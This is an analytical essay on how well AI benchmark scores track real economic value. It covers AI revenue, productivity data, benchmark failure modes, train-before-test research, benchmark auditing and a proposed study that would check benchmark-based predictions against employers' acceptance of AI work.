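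The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. Barak calculates that fully automating an industry that makes up 2% of the economy would raise GDP by about 2%. Automating all cognitive work, which he puts at 30% or more of GDP, would raise it by a little over 40%. The effect could be larger in either case if AI also produced inventions that made other industries more productive.

### Revenue, prices and use

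Companies and consumers are paying far more for AI than they used to. A chart Stewart published in October 2026 puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. These figures depend on how each company counts sales through partners. Reports in September put OpenAI's revenue at $70 billion, but Axios found in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this figure counted those sales in full, as Anthropic does. Fortune (December 2026) put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion for the end of November.

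Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not what they produce with it. A firm that pays $1,000 and saves $10,000 of labour adds as much to the AI developer's revenue as one that pays $1,000 because it fears falling behind and saves nothing. The company that He and colleagues studied increased its monthly spending on Claude Code from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. The extra spending could still have been worthwhile, since $856 is small beside a developer's monthly salary.

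Falling prices can reduce a developer's revenue even when its models remain just as useful. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If a customer kept doing the same work with equally capable models, the developer's revenue from that customer could fall by more than 90% in a year. Cheaper AI also makes more tasks worth automating, as long as people don't have to spend expensive hours checking the results.

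Stewart also reports that the share of people using AI nearly every day more than doubled. Epoch AI's polling found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task (*9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, 2026). The same essay raises the possibility that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index might translate into some amount of revenue, but nobody has established such a rate. A simple correlation between revenue and scores would prove little, because both have risen for years alongside advertising, sales staff and public familiarity with AI.

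### Productivity and jobs

Official US productivity figures have begun to look better. On 8 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Output rose while hours worked did not change, and productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. The share of output that went to workers as pay was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Employment was weak but not collapsing, with unemployment at 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

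If AI were saving labour, it would raise output from the same hours, but so would an ordinary upswing in which firms are slow to hire. The quarterly figure is also volatile. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the estimate from a month earlier, which was 1.3 points lower. In manufacturing, the revision turned a 0.3% rise into a 0.5% fall.

Growth rates over longer periods are steadier but no easier to interpret. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. The current cycle began almost three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the pandemic, so AI can't account for the whole improvement.

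Some economists already see AI's effect in the data. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas first thought that the gains in individual studies were not yet visible in national figures, but changed that assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson also argues that a productivity revival has begun, though he cautions, according to Fortune (2026), that confirming a lasting trend would take several more periods of growth.

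National statistics can't show what progress on one benchmark was worth. If people use AI for 5% of their working hours, and a year of better models cuts the time that work takes by 8%, as in Merali's experiment, that saves 0.4% of all hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the year's productivity growth at 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, then revised it by 0.3 points, a change nearly as large as that saving. Even if economists could isolate the 0.4%, the same models improved on FrontierMath, GDPval and many other tests that year, and economists couldn't tell from a single national figure how much credit each improvement deserves.

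Forecasts of the eventual gain differ widely. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a summary of Merali's work, says the new results raise a pessimistic forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu from 0.5% over a decade to 20%. Merali multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and the average increase in output per hour (175%). But Acemoglu's method uses the fraction of cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. People who produce 2.75 times as much per hour need 64% less time for the same work. Using that figure, the formula gives about 7%. This is still far above Acemoglu's forecast, and it assumes that the 8% yearly saving continues and that firms use AI wherever it can help.

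### Why the gains lag behind the scores

In February 2026 Epoch AI called AI's economic effects "muted", although GPT-5.2 had already matched experts on GDPval. Epoch AI's essay attributes this mismatch to the choice of tests. Benchmarks have to run quickly and regularly, so their designers favour tasks with clear instructions and a definite end. Brand and Burnham note that even GDPval's tasks are self-contained. Epoch AI's own trials support the argument, because the models at the top of its capabilities index still fell short of its employee standard, and work just below that standard may save an employer little.

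Easy grading can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for what happens after AI has done useful work. Developers in Demirer and colleagues' study made 2.8 times as many commits on real projects but only 1.3 times as many releases. Bottlenecks best explain this gap. The overloaded reviewers in He and colleagues' study were one, and Merali's participants, whose grades stayed flat while the models improved, may have been another. Most of this evidence comes from software, though, and nobody knows whether the same bottlenecks would hold back a hospital or a law firm.

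Slow adoption can also help explain why national gains are small, but not why releases lag behind commits among people who have already adopted the tools. The company in a study by He and colleagues put no limit on its staff's use of AI tools and still needed ten months to approach its target. Developers who used AI heavily roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, productive developers may simply use AI more. Fortune quotes Acemoglu's view that productivity gains from any technology require "organizational adjustment", new investment and training.

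Poor measurement hides some benefits. METR's trials missed the tasks on which developers valued AI most, and GDP leaves out most of the benefit when someone uses a free chatbot to do their own tax return. But releases and app downloads, which are fairly direct counts, also rose much less than the amount of code, or not at all. Better statistics would probably reveal more value but not close the whole gap.

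Scores may also overstate ability because developers train for the tests, as Sutskever has suggested. If that were the main cause of the lag, newer models should do little better on unfamiliar work. But in Merali's experiment, models with more training compute produced better work on new professional tasks when working alone, and the GitHub gains grew with each generation of tools. Inflated scores may still explain some of the lag, particularly in fields where developers have few real tasks to train on.

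A large firm could separate these causes by giving its teams different models at random and giving half of the teams extra reviewers. If the better model increased releases only in the teams with extra reviewers, review was the bottleneck. If it made no difference to releases or to the amount of acceptable code written in either group, then its higher benchmark score overstated how much more useful it would be at that firm.

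## How can a benchmark stay informative?

Benchmarks lose their value in several different ways, and a remedy for one of these failures usually does little about the others.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | Private items, replaced regularly | Outsiders can't check the items for errors |
| Different harnesses and budgets | A published harness with fixed limits | Some models do worse than they would in their own harness |
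| Unequal practice | The same training for every model before the test | Evaluators need to be able to train the models |
| Saturation | New kinds of task | Slower, more expensive tests |
| Faulty items or grading | Independent review | Experts' time and access to private items |
| Scores that don't track usefulness | Comparison with real outcomes | Months of work with employers |

### Private items and fixed settings

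Evaluators who test a commercial model usually have to send the test items to its developer's servers, so even private items become less secret with use. Replacing the items limits this exposure, but the new ones may be easier or harder. If a new set is 5 points harder, a model that has improved by 5 points will seem not to have improved. Evaluators can correct for this by running a few older models on both sets.

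Developers can train on material similar to a benchmark's questions even if those questions are kept secret or replaced. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, researchers chose pretraining documents that resembled benchmarks' training questions and kept the test questions out. The resulting models did best on the targeted benchmarks but lost some of their broader abilities. When the researchers instead targeted 39 varied benchmarks, the models remained competitive on the standard tests, which they had not targeted. A benchmark's makers can therefore reduce the harm from this kind of training by covering many kinds of task.

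Benchmark results are also more informative when testers publish their settings, because these vary. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that popular testing libraries use different settings even for temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. One sets it to 0, another to 0.5 and a third to 1. Epoch AI publishes its task definitions for several tests, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, so that outsiders can see how it ran them.

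A fixed budget also makes runs easier to compare, but evaluators have to decide whether to fix tokens or spending. If one model's tokens cost three times as much as another's, an equal token limit allows it three times the spending, while an equal spending limit allows it a third of the tokens. Publishing scores at several budgets avoids the choice but multiplies the cost of testing. Using a single standard harness can also greatly understate a model's ability, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

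### Giving every model the same preparation

Moritz Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine. His group's main remedy is *train-before-test*, in which evaluators give every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. The group had already used this method to remove newer models' lead on two benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* whether it would also make model rankings agree across benchmarks.

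They took 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. For every pairing of model and benchmark, they fine-tuned three copies of the model on the benchmark's training examples, each at a different learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model). They kept the copy that did best on a separate validation set and ran it on the benchmark's test set. This left 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each pairing.

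Kendall's τ measures how closely two tests agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two tests disagreed on average on about 24% of model pairs without the training and 12% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

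Equal preparation also strengthened the general factor. The first statistical dimension explained 70% of the variation in ordinary scores and 86% after the training. Among models from Alibaba's Qwen family, its share rose from 74% to 93%. Some of a model's apparent special strength on a leaderboard may therefore come from practice.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by perplexity on documents from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Perplexity before fine-tuning predicted base models' test rankings after fine-tuning well (τ = 0.78), but was much less predictive for models that had also learned to follow instructions (τ = 0.51). This fits Jared Kaplan's objection that perplexity doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining.

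The agreement between tests may be weaker among leading commercial models. The models in the study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test can separate the largest of those from the smallest. Nearly all the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

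Scores can also depend heavily on the choice of training data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, which needs only one solved example, the score varied by less than a point when they changed the example.

Train-before-test measures a model's potential, which matters to a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot needs to know how well it works as sold. The method is also hardest to use on the models people most want to compare, because some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune them. Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that future ones include one.

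### Burnham's four features

Equal preparation doesn't make a test informative if every leading model scores close to the maximum. Greg Burnham argues in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) that the usual design of reasoning benchmarks is obsolete. Such tests use only text, take experts no more than several hours, are easy to grade, and contain tasks that human experts do better than AI. Burnham thinks a new test has to give up at least one of these features.

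A benchmark can use pictures instead of relying on text alone. Burnham and his colleagues laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored about 40%, while people seemed to manage it in well under half an hour. But a low score on a visual test doesn't show whether the model misread the picture or reasoned badly about it.

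Tests with longer tasks are more expensive to repeat. Epoch AI's SpireClimb has models play Slay the Spire, a card-collecting strategy game, for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart report that at the hardest difficulty GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. If an evaluator could afford only 50 runs per model, each score would have a standard error of more than 5 points, far too large to tell the two models apart.

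When answers are hard to grade, evaluators can submit them to the systems people already use to judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded Google's proofs by the same process as the students'. Burnham suggests entering AI work in short-story contests and submitting it for academic peer review. Tom Adamczewski thinks reviewers might eventually spend 5% or 10% of their reviewing time on AI work, perhaps at AI companies' expense. These methods are slow, since nobody can rerun an annual contest on the day a new model comes out, but Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that he finds this acceptable.

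Tests can also go beyond what human experts can do, as FrontierMath's unsolved problems do. AlgoTune measures how much AI systems can speed up widely used numerical programs, so it can still distinguish between models after they have beaten the human-written version. But it has no known maximum, so if a model makes a program twice as fast, nobody may know whether a tenfold gain was possible.

Burnham described all four directions as far from saturated, but some tests of these kinds may last only months. In half a year, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Burnham's answer is to release a few hard tasks early and change course if models solve them. Another option is to keep the old tasks but score them more strictly, as Humanity's First Exam did by requiring correct answers across repeated tries.

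### Reviewing the benchmarks

New tests can have faulty items too. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, flawed benchmarks can promote weak models and penalise better ones, and developers often use the scores to decide what research to fund. Bean and colleagues offer eight recommendations that a reviewer could use as a checklist:

- Define the ability that the test is meant to measure.
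- Measure that ability and nothing else.
- Choose tasks that represent it.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Compare models with statistical methods.
- Analyse the models' errors.
- Justify the claim that the test is valid.

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart describes as an effort to audit benchmarks and provide consistent information on their quality. Each benchmark can be rated Verified, Flawed or not enough information. Of the eight benchmarks that Mantell and Stewart reported on in October, one was Verified, three were Flawed and four got no verdict.

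Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common faults are. The four without a verdict are still a concern, because buyers can't check those tests either. A benchmark with a Flawed verdict can still give a useful ranking, because errors like FrontierMath's can lower every model's score without changing the order.

Epoch AI both makes and reviews benchmarks, so it judges tests that compete with its own for attention and funding. It published the embarrassing results of its FrontierMath audit, but reviews of its own tests would still be more credible if another organisation did them.

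### Checking scores against outcomes

A carefully built benchmark can still be a poor guide to useful work. Zhang and colleagues say their rankings have external validity, by which they mean that the rankings carry over from one benchmark to another. Checking rankings against a measure outside the benchmarks, such as whether clients accepted the work, is a stricter test.

Agreement between tests is a weak substitute for this. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between two tests was 0.79. Suppose one test also has a correlation of 0.6 with accepted work. The second test's correlation with accepted work must then lie within

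0.79 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.6²))

which runs from about 0 to 0.96. The second test could be an excellent guide to useful work or no guide at all.

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) comes closer to external validation. Its method weights test items so that models' scores reproduce an outside ranking, such as one based on human evaluations. Weights learned from small and medium-sized models also ranked much larger ones well. The result is only as good as the outside ranking, and people can prefer an answer for its style, so accepted work would be a better criterion.

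### A study that could fail

No study appears to have fixed its predictions before a model's release and then checked them against real work. To run such a study, evaluators could ask employers to accept or reject work that ten existing models did on real assignments. They would then fit a formula that predicts the acceptance rate from published benchmark scores, and publish the formula before the next model came out. On release day, anyone could enter the new model's scores and get a prediction that nobody could adjust afterwards. The evaluators would not need early access to the model.

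Employers would then give the model assignments that had come up since its release, so they could not have been in its training data. The person who ordered each piece of work would decide whether to accept it without knowing which model had produced it.

The formula would have to beat a prediction based on release date alone, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Suppose the prediction based on date is that employers will accept 24% of the work, and the prediction based on scores is 30%. With 400 assignments, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a result of 31% would clearly favour the scores. One success could be luck, so the evaluators would need to repeat the test on perhaps 20 models, which would not take long at the current pace of releases. If predictions based on scores were no better than those based on date, buyers could ignore the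 scores and choose a recent model.

A second part of the study could measure uplift by randomly giving workers either the new model or its predecessor. Since every worker would have AI, the trial would avoid most of the refusals that undermined METR's second experiment. The evaluators would time each task, including any checking and repairs, until the client accepted the result.

Detecting small gains requires large trials. In Merali's experiment, a year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. A trial would need roughly 560 tasks per group to detect a cut of that size, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of task time and the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. If each task took four hours at $60 an hour, wages for both groups would total about $270,000, though employers would be paying for much of that work anyway.

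### Who could pay

AI companies can afford to fund benchmarks, but a sponsor can receive ownership of the problems in return, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Burnham suggested on Epoch AI's podcast that spending on benchmarks could reasonably be measured as a share of AI companies' revenue. The October chart that Stewart published put the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion. One dollar in every 10,000 of that would raise $10.5 million a year, enough for more than 35 such uplift trials.

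AI companies could pay for benchmarks through an independent fund, under a published contract. No contributor would own the tasks, see them in advance or get the results before the public. This would keep one company from gaining an advantage over another, but they would all still benefit from findings that made AI look useful.

Governments and employers have more reason to want to know when models fail, because they pay for models that don't help. Employers could contribute assignments and staff time instead of money, though any that also sell AI should not choose or judge the assignments. A developer's servers would still process every assignment its model attempted, so evaluators would need new assignments to test that developer's next model.
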